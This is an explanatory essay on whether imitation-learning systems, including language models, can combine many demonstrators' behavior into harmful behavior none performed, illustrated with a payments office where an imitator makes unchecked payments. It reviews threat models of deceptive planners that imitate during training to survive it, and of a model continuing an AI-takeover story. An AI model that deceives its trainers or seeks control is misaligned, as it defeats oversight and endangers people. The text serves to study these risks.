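# How imitation learners can combine many people's behavior into behavior that none of them performed

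## Imitation learners, their demonstrators and the safety claim in dispute

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from records of how others have acted. Training gives the program examples of what somebody did in various situations and adjusts it until it tends to do the same. Nobody writes down a goal for it or scores its results. This approach suits skills that are easier to show than to describe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots and other physical systems, gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup.

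An imitation learner, or imitator, is a program that learns from the recorded behavior of people or other programs, called demonstrators. Most of the literature says "expert" instead of demonstrator, though Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that the expert can follow any policy and need not be good at the task. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the field as learning from one or more proficient agents, human or otherwise, and call the whole group "the expert". The singular noun hides the fact that when people have different habits, it isn't obvious what it means to act as they act.

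Some researchers think imitation is a comparatively safe way to build powerful AI. They reason that a program that imitates ordinary people should be about as dangerous as ordinary people. The objection is that a program trained on many people might combine a harmless piece of behavior from each into something harmful that none of them did.

### The payments office

A company might divide the work of paying its bills among three clerks. The registration clerk adds new suppliers to the books after confirming that they exist. The approval clerk compares each invoice with what the company ordered and received, and approves it if they match. The payment clerk releases the money. Accountants call this separation of duties, and it is meant to ensure that no payment relies on one person's judgment alone.

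Each step is harmless, and the office completes all three for the same supplier many times a day. But if a single actor registers a supplier, approves its invoice and releases the payment, the company has paid out money that nobody else checked. No clerk has ever done all three for one supplier. Suppose the company trains an imitator on a year of records from all three clerks and runs it in the same software. The worry is that it will eventually make an unchecked payment.

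This example assumes that the software would let any clerk do all three jobs, and that each clerk keeps to one because of an office rule. If passwords stopped them from doing the others, their clean record would be evidence about the passwords rather than the clerks, and we would have no reason to expect the same record from an imitator with all three passwords.

### Policies and trajectories

An imitator learns a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given what has happened so far. This probability is usually written $\pi(a \mid h)$, where $a$ is the action and $h$ is the history. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) lets the policy depend on the entire history. Other work often lets it depend only on the present state, such as what is on the screen.

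Say the approval clerk approves 95% of the invoices that match an order and sends the other 5% back for a second look. Her policy for a matching invoice is then 0.95 for "approve" and 0.05 for "send back". An imitator that approved every matching invoice would agree with her on most of them but would be a flawed copy, because it would never send any back. The records don't contain these probabilities. As Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis explain, an imitation learner sees only the action the expert took, so it has to estimate the probabilities from many cases.

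A trajectory is one complete sequence of actions and observations, such as everything a clerk sees and does between logging in and logging out. A policy assigns a probability to a whole trajectory by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. If ten matching invoices arrive and the clerk approves each one independently with probability 0.95, she approves all ten with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60.

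The most widely used training method, behavior cloning, treats imitation as a prediction problem. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, describe how it works for a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly gives the network a situation from the records and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the network assigns more probability to the action the person took. Once trained, the network will face some situations that are not in the records. *Physical AI* notes that the training data cover the states the demonstrators reached but not the ones a robot reaches through its own mistakes, such as a slightly crooked grasp.

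### Language models as imitators of millions

A language model does the same thing with words. It is a network that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat this as a special case of behavior cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the only effect of an action is to make the text one token longer. A finished text is a trajectory, with probability

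$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A language model's demonstrators are whoever wrote its training text. Language models are first trained at length on huge text collections (pretraining), then usually more briefly on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning). Both stages are mainly imitation, according to *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

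A large language model probably has many millions of demonstrators. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens and lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the sources. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains in a single crawl, which came slightly too late for Astra but gives some idea of the scale. The number of domains is a poor guide to the number of people, since one forum can hold the writing of a million users and one company can run a thousand sites.

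Some of the demonstrators are other AI models. OpenAI generated part of Astra's training data with its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also lists data from other models. So even a perfect guarantee that a model behaves no worse than its demonstrators would partly compare it with older models.

The assistants that people use are trained with more than imitation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which pretraining produces a model that predicts how documents continue, and post-training then reinforces helpful and accurate responses and makes harmful ones less likely. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists reinforcement learning alongside pretraining as part of how that model was made. Reinforcement learning rewards actions for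 their results, whether or not any demonstrator ever took them, so the claim that a model stays within its demonstrators' behavior does not necessarily hold after this training.

The dispute is therefore about what the imitation stage guarantees about how a model would behave if training stopped there. This could also matter a lot for finished products. Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly refines a character the model already learned to simulate during pretraining, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

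### Support, events and mixtures

Write $P(\tau)$ for the probability that some actor produces the trajectory $\tau$. The support of $P$ is the set of trajectories with more than zero probability:

$$\operatorname{supp}(P)=\{\tau : P(\tau)>0\}.$$

It contains everything the actor could produce, including what it would produce once in a billion years.

An event is a set of trajectories, and its probability is the sum of theirs:

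$$P(E)=\sum_{\tau\in E}P(\tau).$$

In principle, any set of trajectories can be an event, but the events that matter for safety group trajectories by what they do or bring about, regardless of wording. Such an event is a behavior. For example, "One actor registers a supplier, approves its invoice and releases the payment" is a behavior that includes both the session in which the supplier is a stationer owed $40 and the one in which it is a builder owed $40,000. The description has to specify a single actor because it would otherwise include routine work in which different people carry out the three steps.

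Cohen and colleagues say the aim of imitation is that, with the imitator in charge, events unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting the whole time. The comparison therefore keeps the environment the same, including the software and access, and changes only the actor.

With several demonstrators there has to be some way of combining them, and the simplest is the trajectory-level mixture. Pick one demonstrator at random and let that one act from start to finish. If demonstrator $i$ has probability $w_i$ of being picked, then

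$$P_{\text{mix}}(\tau)=\sum_i w_i P_i(\tau).$$

The weights are often very unequal. Developers trained early language models on BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books from one website. BookCorpus has no reliable list of authors, but *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) estimates how unevenly they contributed by using a later collection of free books from the same website. The most prolific tenth of that collection's 29,272 authors wrote 59% of its words.

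An imitator doesn't literally pick a person and stick with them, since it chooses one action at a time. It can produce the same distribution anyway, provided that it weights each demonstrator's policy by how likely that demonstrator is to be the one behind the history so far:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid h)=\sum_i \Pr(i \mid h)\,\pi_i(a \mid h).$$

In the payments office, only the registration clerk registers suppliers, so once a session contains a registration, $\Pr(i \mid h)$ is 1 for her and 0 for the others. Every later action in that session is then one she might have taken, which excludes approving invoices because she never does that.

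Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a small case of this kind. He imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, even statements that contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who writes only what he or she believes. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 such articles of ten statements each, without author labels, and then used it to generate new articles. Of these, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an O-type author, close to the equal shares of the three types. A simple classifier could also predict the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy, so that state encoded something like $\Pr(i \mid h)$.

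The result is encouraging, but it can't settle much about whether imitation learners combine different people's behavior, because an article that began as A's and continued as B's would look exactly like the work of an O-type author, and the count would have included it in the 36%.

### The two claims

The first claim is that an imitator does only what its demonstrators do. Call it the imitation claim. Let $\hat P$ be the distribution of the trained imitator and $P_i$ that of demonstrator $i$ in the same environment. The claim is that for every behavior $E$,

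$$\hat P(E)\le \max_i P_i(E).$$

In words, the claim is that the imitator is no more likely to do $E$ than the demonstrator most prone to it. If none of the demonstrators would ever do $E$, the imitator won't either. Any practical version would add a small allowance for training error. Another version concerns exact trajectories. In that version, $\operatorname{supp}(\hat P)$ lies inside the combined supports of the demonstrators, so the imitator never writes a text that none of them could have written. The two versions are easy to confuse, but their value as safety guarantees differs greatly.

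Cohen and Hutter's thesis is much narrower than the full imitation claim. They argue that advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction, which is a single, extreme behavior. An unchecked payment is a much smaller departure from what people do, so someone could accept their thesis and still expect many unchecked payments.

The second claim is about filtering. Suppose someone ranks the demonstrators by the harm in their records and drops the worst of them before training. Let $G$ be the people who remain and $\hat P_G$ the imitator trained on them. The subtractive bound is the claim that this imitator does nothing worse than the people in $G$ do. For every level of harm $c$,

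$$\hat P_G(\text{harm}>c)\le \max_{i\in G}P_i(\text{harm}>c).$$

Developers already do something loosely similar. OpenAI says it filters Astra's training data for quality and safety, although it describes screening the content rather than ranking the people who wrote it.

Suppose the office also had a fourth clerk, who approved invoices for goods that never arrived and took a share of the money. The company deletes all his records and trains an imitator on the other three clerks, who are honest and never do anything worse than mistype an amount. According to the subtractive bound, the imitator will do nothing worse than that either. If it makes an unchecked payment, and an unchecked payment is worse than a typing error, then the bound is false for this office, even though the filtering removed every dishonest act from the data.

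Both claims are true of the trajectory-level mixture because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. But a trained imitator only approximates that mixture. Foster and colleagues proved that if the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, behavior cloning brings the distribution over whole trajectories closer to the demonstrator's as records accumulate, at a rate that need not get worse for longer trajectories. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that without this condition, the errors can grow with trajectory length. The condition fails, for example, when the demonstrator acts on the whole history but the model's input is only the current state.

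There are three views on these claims. The first, which Cohen and Hutter defend, is that good imitation guarantees safety, since a learner that did what no human does would be imitating badly. The second is that imitators combine different people's behavior into something new, because a fragment of one person's behavior can lead into a fragment of another's. The third, which draws on Cohen and colleagues, is that a guarantee needs a learner that asks a demonstrator for help when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do. The views differ on whether a safety bound can cover texts or only behaviors defined by their meaning, whether trained imitators really recombine fragments from different people, whether harmless fragments combine into harmful behavior, and whether removing the worst contributors limits what an imitator can assemble from the rest.

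## The view that good imitation is itself the guarantee

Cohen and Hutter note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, meaning a position that leaves everyone else defenseless. They also predict that very few people who somehow reached that position would accept human extinction. If a program trained to imitate people took control and let humanity die out, it would depart from human behavior in both respects. It would be easy to tell apart from a person, which would make it a very poor imitator. Advanced imitation learners will probably imitate well, so they probably won't do this.

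This conclusion is about a behavior, so it leaves the imitator free to write sentences that nobody has written before.

Cohen and Hutter also think the argument shifts the burden of proof to anyone who predicts a catastrophe. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from humans, a target they consider safe as far as extinction goes, so a critic should explain, step by step, how training would miss it. They don't have this confidence in reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, because developers train those to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict such planners without imposing the same rules on imitators.

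### Six stories about how training could miss

Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper, published in *AI Magazine* in 2025, replying to six such explanations. Three involve a planner hidden inside the imitator. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that very accurate prediction requires some component to choose what to compute, that this component must have a goal, and that control over humanity would help with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component's choices have only ever affected the calculation around it. A simple model of that calculation explains everything the component has observed, so the component is unlikely to arrive at a much more complicated model in which its choices affect the outside world.

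Yudkowsky later argued that a program able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a plan computed to predict someone remains part of a prediction unless something carries it out. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a planner that imitates well during training in order to survive it, then pursues its own goal. Cohen and Hutter expect training to replace such a planner with something more useful, because its only useful work during training would be approving the output of the part that does the imitating. They admit that this reply is inconclusive because it depends on how the network is built.

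In the other three stories, a learner draws the wrong lesson from its data. David Krueger suggests that a learner might settle on "do this as well as possible" because it is often a simpler rule than "do this as a person would". Cohen and Hutter respond that the learner has to explain the whole training set, and people plainly don't plan optimally across all of it. Paul Christiano imagined a learner that gives weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are feeding it its data and will later slip in harmful errors. But leaving the beings out gives a simpler explanation of the same data. In a short story by Gwern Branwen, a model comes to treat its own recent actions as the opening of a story about an AI takeover, and continues that story. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author can describe a takeover but doesn't know how to accomplish one, and an imitator of that author wouldn't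 either.

All six stories could happen to a program trained on one person's records, so a reader could accept every reply and still wonder what happens when the records come from a million people.

### Why a perfect imitator never joins two people together

The case for safety extends to many demonstrators if the imitator reproduces the trajectory-level mixture. A short derivation shows that a perfect imitator does so, even though it chooses one step at a time.

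Write $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ for a trajectory and $x_{<t}$ for the part before step $t$. The mixture is $P(x)=\sum_i w_iP_i(x)$. The probability of the next step is the probability of the history with that step added, divided by the probability of the history alone:

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,P_i(x_{<t})\,P_i(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(x_{<t})}=\sum_i w_i(x_{<t})\,P_i(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

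where

$$w_i(x_{<t})=\frac{w_i\,P_i(x_{<t})}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(x_{<t})}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the new weight $w_i(x_{<t})$ is $\Pr(i\mid h)$, the probability that person $i$ produced the history $h$. If the trajectory includes replies from the software, the probabilities of those replies don't depend on who is acting, so they cancel.

Multiplying the step probabilities gives back the mixture, because each numerator cancels the next denominator:

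$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{P(x_1)}{1}\cdot\frac{P(x_1,x_2)}{P(x_1)}\cdots\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})}=P(x).$$

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies the same identity to an idealized learner that weighs competing hypotheses about a demonstrator instead of weighing different people.

The bound on behaviors follows by adding up the trajectories in an event $E$:

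$$P(E)=\sum_{x\in E}\sum_i w_iP_i(x)=\sum_i w_iP_i(E)\le\max_i P_i(E).$$

It holds for every event at once, including harmful ones that nobody has thought to list.

Suppose the three clerks in the payments office log in equally often. Any of them might begin by looking up a supplier, but only the registration clerk registers suppliers.

| | Registration clerk | Approval clerk | Payment clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
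| Weight at login | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of starting with a look-up | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weight after the look-up | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance of registering the supplier next | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight after the registration | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After a look-up, the imitator registers the supplier with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. One session in three begins with a look-up, so one in ten begins with a look-up followed by a registration. A clerk picked at random produces that sequence equally often (1/3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1). As long as the imitator still has the registration in memory, the registration rules out a later approval, so the unchecked payment never happens.

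For behaviors that somebody engages in, the mixture's rate is usually below the bound. If the approval clerk passes a mismatched invoice in 1% of her sessions and the others never do, the bound is 1% but the imitator's rate is a third of that.

However, the derivation doesn't cover histories that no demonstrator could have produced alone. For these, every $P_i(x_{<t})$ is zero, and the formula for the weights becomes zero divided by zero. For example, a supervisor might start a session by registering a supplier and approving its invoice, then hand the session to the imitator. No clerk has ever been in that position, so the mixture doesn't define the imitator's next step.

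### How close training comes

No real imitator is perfect, so it matters how close ordinary training comes to perfect imitation. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that, ignoring limits on computation, training a model to predict the next token well is equivalent to training it to predict whole documents well. Those limits can matter a great deal. For example, a person can choose two large primes, multiply them, and write a sentence that gives the product followed by its factors. An imitator generating that sentence from left to right has to factor the product, which is thought to be infeasible once the primes are big enough. The weights in the derivation always exist mathematically, but a real program may have no practical way to compute the resulting probabilities.

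Cao and Vempala's main theorem comes close to a mathematical version of Cohen and Hutter's claim that a badly behaved imitator would be easy to detect. It covers yes-or-no tests applied to a human-written opening and the next $k$ tokens. A test's advantage, $\alpha$, is how much more often the result is yes when a model wrote those tokens than when a person did. Cao and Vempala prove that making the flagged continuations less likely would lower the model's average prediction loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ per token. So if a slightly larger network can't reduce the loss by that much, no test of limited size has an advantage as large as $\alpha$, including tests the developers don't know about.

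In the office example, the test could be whether 1,000 tokens complete an unchecked payment. The clerks never do this, so the test's advantage is the rate at which the imitator does. To keep every such advantage below 1%, the remaining improvement has to be less than 25 billionths of a unit of loss per token. Even then, the imitator could make an unchecked payment in just under 1% of continuations. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size, and the network may need a number of computing steps that grows exponentially with $k$. Each test also starts from an opening that a person wrote, so it could miss a model that drifts away from human behavior over a stretch much longer than $k$ tokens.

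The result of Foster and colleagues covers entire trajectories. They measure the distance between the imitator's distribution $\hat P$ and the expert's $P^\star$ by the squared Hellinger distance, which for a countable set of trajectories is

$$D^2=\sum_\tau\left(\sqrt{\hat P(\tau)}-\sqrt{P^\star(\tau)}\right)^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network could represent, one of which must be the expert's. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let the expert be the whole office's mixture, and let $E$ be something that no clerk would ever do. Then $P^\star(\tau)$ is zero throughout $E$, the terms for those trajectories add up to exactly $\hat P(E)$, and

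$$\hat P(E)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This is probably the best mathematical support for the view that good imitation is enough. For anything the demonstrators would never do, the chance that the learner does it shrinks in proportion to the amount of data.

The guarantee is much less reassuring once actual numbers are put into the formula. An imitator with 1,000 on-off settings, trained on 100,000 sessions, gets a ceiling of about 1.4% at 99% confidence. A network with a billion 16-bit numbers would need more than 22 billion sessions to get a ceiling below 100%. Real networks presumably do far better than this crude count implies, but the formula doesn't show that, so the evidence for their safety has to come from testing them.

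The errors are also likely to lean toward allowing actions that people never take. Suppose people never take some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitator's average loss at that step rises by only about 0.001. If people take the action once in 1,000 times and the imitator gives it no probability at all, the loss is infinite. Cohen and colleagues note that this kind of training ensures that an imitator covers what people do, but is much weaker at making it exclude what they don't do.

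Cohen and colleagues found signs of this in Mixtral, a language model that had only been pretrained. The model played a teacher talking to a student, and they used reinforcement learning to reward it when the student's replies sounded positive, while limiting how far it could move from its original behavior. The teacher learned to stay silent much of the time. Under the tighter of two limits, this roughly meant that the original model already gave such behavior a chance of at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues did not count such cases in the training data, but they doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the imitator seems to have made this behavior more likely than it is among people. They also say that it would seldom appear in ordinary samples from the imitator, and that the reward brought it out.

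### Ability and will

In a spring 2024 discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett raised the main objection, which better training wouldn't answer. He agreed with their conclusion but thought the reasoning was weak. Nobody has taken control of humanity, he wrote, because nobody has had the ability. There are no data on whether people would do it if they could. Barnett expects imitators to be safe mainly because he doubts they will become powerful enough to be dangerous, and he considers their weakness a poor thing to rely on in the long run.

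Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, replied that few people even try to gain that kind of power. Someone given $10 million would have little reason to risk it for $10 trillion, and a good imitator would act with the same caution. People also tend to gain power gradually, so an imitator that gained it suddenly would already be behaving unlike them. He also argued that people seek power partly to win praise, and human extinction would leave nobody to praise them.

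Barnett answered that gradual gains mostly reflect what people can do, not what they want. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. He accepted that most people wouldn't choose extinction, but called this an extrapolation to circumstances nobody has experienced.

Barnett's point seems right about control, but it weakens the claim about extinction much less, because Cohen and Hutter's prediction that very few people would accept extinction is about what people would choose. An imitator that sought wealth and power as eagerly as an ambitious person could still be alarming, and little in the historical record is reassuring about that.

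The objection also has less force against a perfect imitator than against an imperfect one. $P_i(E)$ is the probability that person $i$ brings about $E$, so it reflects both what she wants and what she knows how to do. If the approval clerk wants to forge an invoice but doesn't know how, an exact copy of her wouldn't know how either. Cohen and Hutter rely on the same inability in their answer to Branwen's story, where the imitated author doesn't know how to take over the world. The trouble would come from a program with human motives and more than human ability.

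*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that imitation could produce such a program. Developers train language models on nearly all written text, so a model could plan with broader knowledge than any one person has, and carry out its plans faster than any person could. By contrast, the trajectory-level mixture contains both the chemist's and the lawyer's knowledge, but each trajectory contains only what one of them knows. A program that used both in a single plan would no longer be the mixture, so the bound would not cover it.

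Even a perfect imitator could have the advantages of speed and of being copied. The bound applies to one trajectory at a time. If the worst clerk would steal in one session in a million, she may never do it in her career, but a company that runs her imitator for 10 million sessions should expect about ten thefts.

Geoffrey Miller raised another problem in the same discussion: some demonstrators, such as radical environmentalists and religious extremists, might want humanity to die out. Grilo replied that such groups won't be the ones training the most powerful models, and that most people who call for a smaller population wouldn't kill anyone to get it. Grilo's first point confuses developers with demonstrators, since a well-meaning developer can still collect an extremist's writing. Extremists therefore count in $\max_i P_i(E)$, which could be much higher than an ordinary person's $P_i(E)$.

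An author's share of the mixture may be tiny overall but large in a particular conversation. Suppose one extremist accounts for a millionth of the training text, and a user supplies an opening that he would be 10 million times likelier to write than the other authors on average. The odds that he is the author become ten to one in his favor, so a perfect imitator would continue as him about 91% of the time. The bound still holds, but the continuation now depends mostly on the person who sets its upper limit.

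### What people have done and what they would do

The disagreement between Barnett and Grilo depends on what $P_i$ means. It could be how often something appears in person $i$'s records, or how often she would do it in the imitator's place, with the same software, access and requests. The inequality requires the second meaning, and the derivation does not show that a person with a clean record has a small $P_i(E)$.

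Even if nothing about the job changes, a record of past sessions can't rule out rare failures. If 3,000 independent sessions contain no unchecked payment, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. More such sessions would lower that limit, as long as they resemble the ones the imitator will face.

More records of the same kind don't help with a situation that has never come up. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealized learner that starts with some weight on every rule a computer could follow, and more on simpler rules. One rule might be that the payment clerk pays approved invoices. Another might be that she does this until the first day she can approve invoices herself, and from then on approves and pays her own. The records contain no such day, so both rules fit them equally well, and more records of ordinary work don't change their relative weight.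 If the second rule takes 20 more bits to write down, it has about a millionth of the first rule's weight until that day arrives.

A one-in-a-million risk may be acceptable for one clerk and one rule, but there are many such rules, and no computer can run the idealized learner. A language model also has more evidence than the office example provides, since its training text describes many people who unexpectedly gained power. Those accounts are indirect evidence about any particular demonstrator, and many are fiction.

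The office could collect better evidence by giving each clerk all three jobs for a month and watching what she does. The learner that Cohen and colleagues designed in 2022 does something similar by asking for help as it runs.

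## The view that imitators join people together into something new

A perfect imitator takes the whole session into account, so it never switches from one person to another. A memoryless imitator can switch because it chooses each step from the current state alone. If two people pass through the same state, it can arrive by one person's route and leave by the other's.

*Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) describes this joining mathematically. Robotics researchers call it stitching and mostly want more of it, because a robot that can join pieces of old runs needs fewer new runs. The same mathematics also applies when the joined pieces do harm.

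### What a memoryless imitator gets right and wrong

In their setup, several policies produce the records. Each trajectory comes from one policy, picked at random, and the records leave out which one it was. The policies could belong to different users, or to one user with different goals. Behavior cloning on the pooled records then gives

$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s)=\sum_i \Pr(i\mid s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s),$$

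which is the perfect imitator's formula with the present state $s$ in place of the history $h$. At each state, the clone averages the demonstrators' policies, giving more weight to those who are more often there.

Overall, the clone visits every state as often as the demonstrators do. Ghugare and colleagues measure this by discounted occupancy,

$$d(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s),$$

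where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. Road traffic shows why the visits match. If 60% of the cars at a junction turn left, and the clone turns left there 60% of the time, it sends the right share of traffic down each road, so the next junctions also get the right share.

Without discounting, a memoryless policy can't always match how often a policy with memory takes each action. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives the example of a policy that picks its first action by a coin toss between A and B, then does A forever. It does B 0.5 times on average, whereas a memoryless policy does B either never or infinitely often.

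Even when the clone's visits match the demonstrators', the visit counts don't show how each trajectory reached a state. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* that what tends to follow a given state and action generally differs between the clone and the demonstrators.

Ghugare and colleagues prove this with a five-state example. One demonstrator always goes from state 2 to state 3 and then up to state 5. The other always goes from state 1 to state 3 and then right to state 4. States 4 and 5 are dead ends. Each demonstrator supplies half the records, so in state 3 the clone learns to go up half the time and right half the time, wherever it started.

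| Route | Share of the records | Share of the clone's runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 → 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 → 3 → 5 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 → 3 → 5 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 → 3 → 4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Half the clone's runs follow a route that no demonstrator took, yet the clone ends in state 4 half the time and in state 5 half the time, as the demonstrators do. Even with infinitely many records, the clone would still go from 2 to 4 in half of the runs that start in 2, because the demonstrators leave state 3 by both exits equally often.

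### Counting the routes

The share of new routes grows quickly as people cross paths more often. Suppose $m$ equally weighted demonstrators all pass through the same $k$ shared states, and each has a different way of covering every stretch before, between and after them. There are $k+1$ stretches and $m$ ways to cover each, so a memoryless imitator can follow $m^{k+1}$ routes, all equally likely. The demonstrators took only $m$ of them. The demonstrated share is therefore

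$$\frac{m}{m^{k+1}}=m^{-k}.$$

With two demonstrators and one shared state, as in the five-state example, there are four routes, and the imitator follows a demonstrated one in half of its runs. With ten shared states, there are 2,048 routes, and that share falls to about 0.1%. Real people often act alike, which reduces the number of distinct routes. The count also doesn't separate harmful routes from pointless ones.

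Memory changes these numbers a lot. Ghugare and colleagues describe a range of policies, from staying with one demonstrator throughout to choosing again at every step. A policy in between might switch once, twice, or $n$ times. They prove that allowing more switches never shrinks the set of states the policy could reach.

Suppose an imitator with a memory loses track of which of two people it is imitating at 1% of shared states, and then picks one of them at random. It would switch people at 0.5% of shared states. About 5% of runs with ten shared states would include at least one switch, compared with more than 99% of runs with a thousand. The constant 1% may not hold, however, because under Foster and colleagues' conditions the total error over a trajectory need not grow with its length.

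### The payments office without a memory

Suppose each session in the payments office concerns one supplier, and the screen shows only what that supplier needs next. The registration clerk registers a new supplier, sees that an invoice now needs approval, and logs out because approvals aren't her job. The approval clerk opens that same screen, approves the invoice, sees that a payment is due, and logs out. The payment clerk opens the screen showing the payment due and pays it. To keep the numbers simple, every invoice matches its order, and each clerk has the same number of sessions.

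The registration clerk and the approval clerk see the screen with an invoice awaiting approval equally often. The registration clerk logs out at that point, while the approval clerk approves the invoice, so a memoryless imitator approves it half the time. On the screen with a payment due, it pays half the time for the same reason. It therefore approves the invoice and releases the money after a quarter of its registrations. One session in three begins with a registration, so one in twelve ends in an unchecked payment.

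The office's totals would look normal. The imitator registers a supplier in a third of its sessions, approves an invoice in a third and makes a payment in a third, like the clerks. But for a quarter of its payments, it also registered the supplier and approved the invoice. An auditor would have to follow individual suppliers to notice this.

The company could prevent this by including the full session log in the imitator's input. If the imitator used the log perfectly, the mixture bound would apply again. Modern language models do read their history, so anyone who argues that they recombine people's behavior has to explain why they would fail to use that history properly.

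### How a learner with a memory can lose track

The simplest reason is that the history may not fit, because every network has a limit on how much it can take in at once. One network that Ghugare and colleagues trained could take in only five time steps. Current language models can take in far more, but a long job can still exceed their limit. If a program replaces the early part of the log with a summary such as "supplier is registered", it removes the fact that matters here, which is who registered the supplier.

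Fitting errors are another reason imitators combine people's behavior. *Physical AI* separates mistakes in copying recorded actions from two other problems, averaging different strategies and drifting into unfamiliar states. All three can make a learner mix demonstrators' behavior. If one driver passes a tree on the left and another on the right, a learner that averages their steering hits the tree. Drift can leave the learner with a history that matches no demonstrator's, and then the records don't determine whom it should follow.

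Some evidence suggests that language models are poor at imitating a single author. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), a model was given five of a blogger's posts, and the text it wrote was less similar to that blogger's writing than other bloggers' posts were. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) suggests that each model has its own style, unlike any human author's. Training that goes beyond imitation may explain part of this.

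A prompt can also ask for a mixture of different people's writing. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) mentions a Shakespearean sonnet about an episode of a television show. Shakespeare never watched television, so the model has to take the style from him and the plot from someone else. A model that wrote only from Shakespeare's point of view couldn't fulfil the request.

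Finally, developers often adjust the probabilities before the program chooses each word. Sampling at a low temperature makes likely choices even likelier, and at the lowest setting the program always takes the likeliest. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that when experts all face the same inputs and count equally, an imitator sampled in the ordinary way can't do better on average than the best expert. Low-temperature sampling acts as a majority vote among the experts, which can do better than any of them.

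A majority vote can also remove precautions. Suppose a larger office has three payment clerks. Before paying, the first always phones the supplier, the second always verifies the bank account and the third always asks a manager to sign. Each clerk does only their own check, so every payment gets one check, but two of the three clerks skip any given check. A memoryless imitator would skip all three about 30% of the time with ordinary sampling, and every time at the lowest temperature. A perfect imitator with a memory would always perform one check, even at the lowest temperature, because the only clerk who skips the first two checks always performs the third.

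More generally, making choices sharper can't make a perfect imitator do something that none of its demonstrators could ever do, since an action with zero probability stays at zero. But sharper choices can still break the bound on behaviors, even with one demonstrator. The approval clerk sends back 5% of matching invoices for a second look, so the chance that she approves 1,000 in a row is about 1 in $2\times10^{22}$. At the lowest temperature, her imitator approves all 1,000 every time.

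### Knowledge from many people in one network

In these examples, an imitator switches between people who act separately. An imitator might also combine what those people know. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that training makes a language model mimic a group rather than a person, and they distinguish several ways the model could outperform every member of the group.

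One way to combine people's behavior is selection. If cryptographers write most of the answers about codes and lawyers write most of the answers about contracts, the model will tend to answer each question as the right specialist would. This again weights people by how likely they are to be the one answering. Abreu and colleagues show that, for two experts, this weighting helps only if the expert more likely to meet a question also tends to answer it better. Cunningham notes that it would also lead a model to answer astrology questions as an astrologer would.

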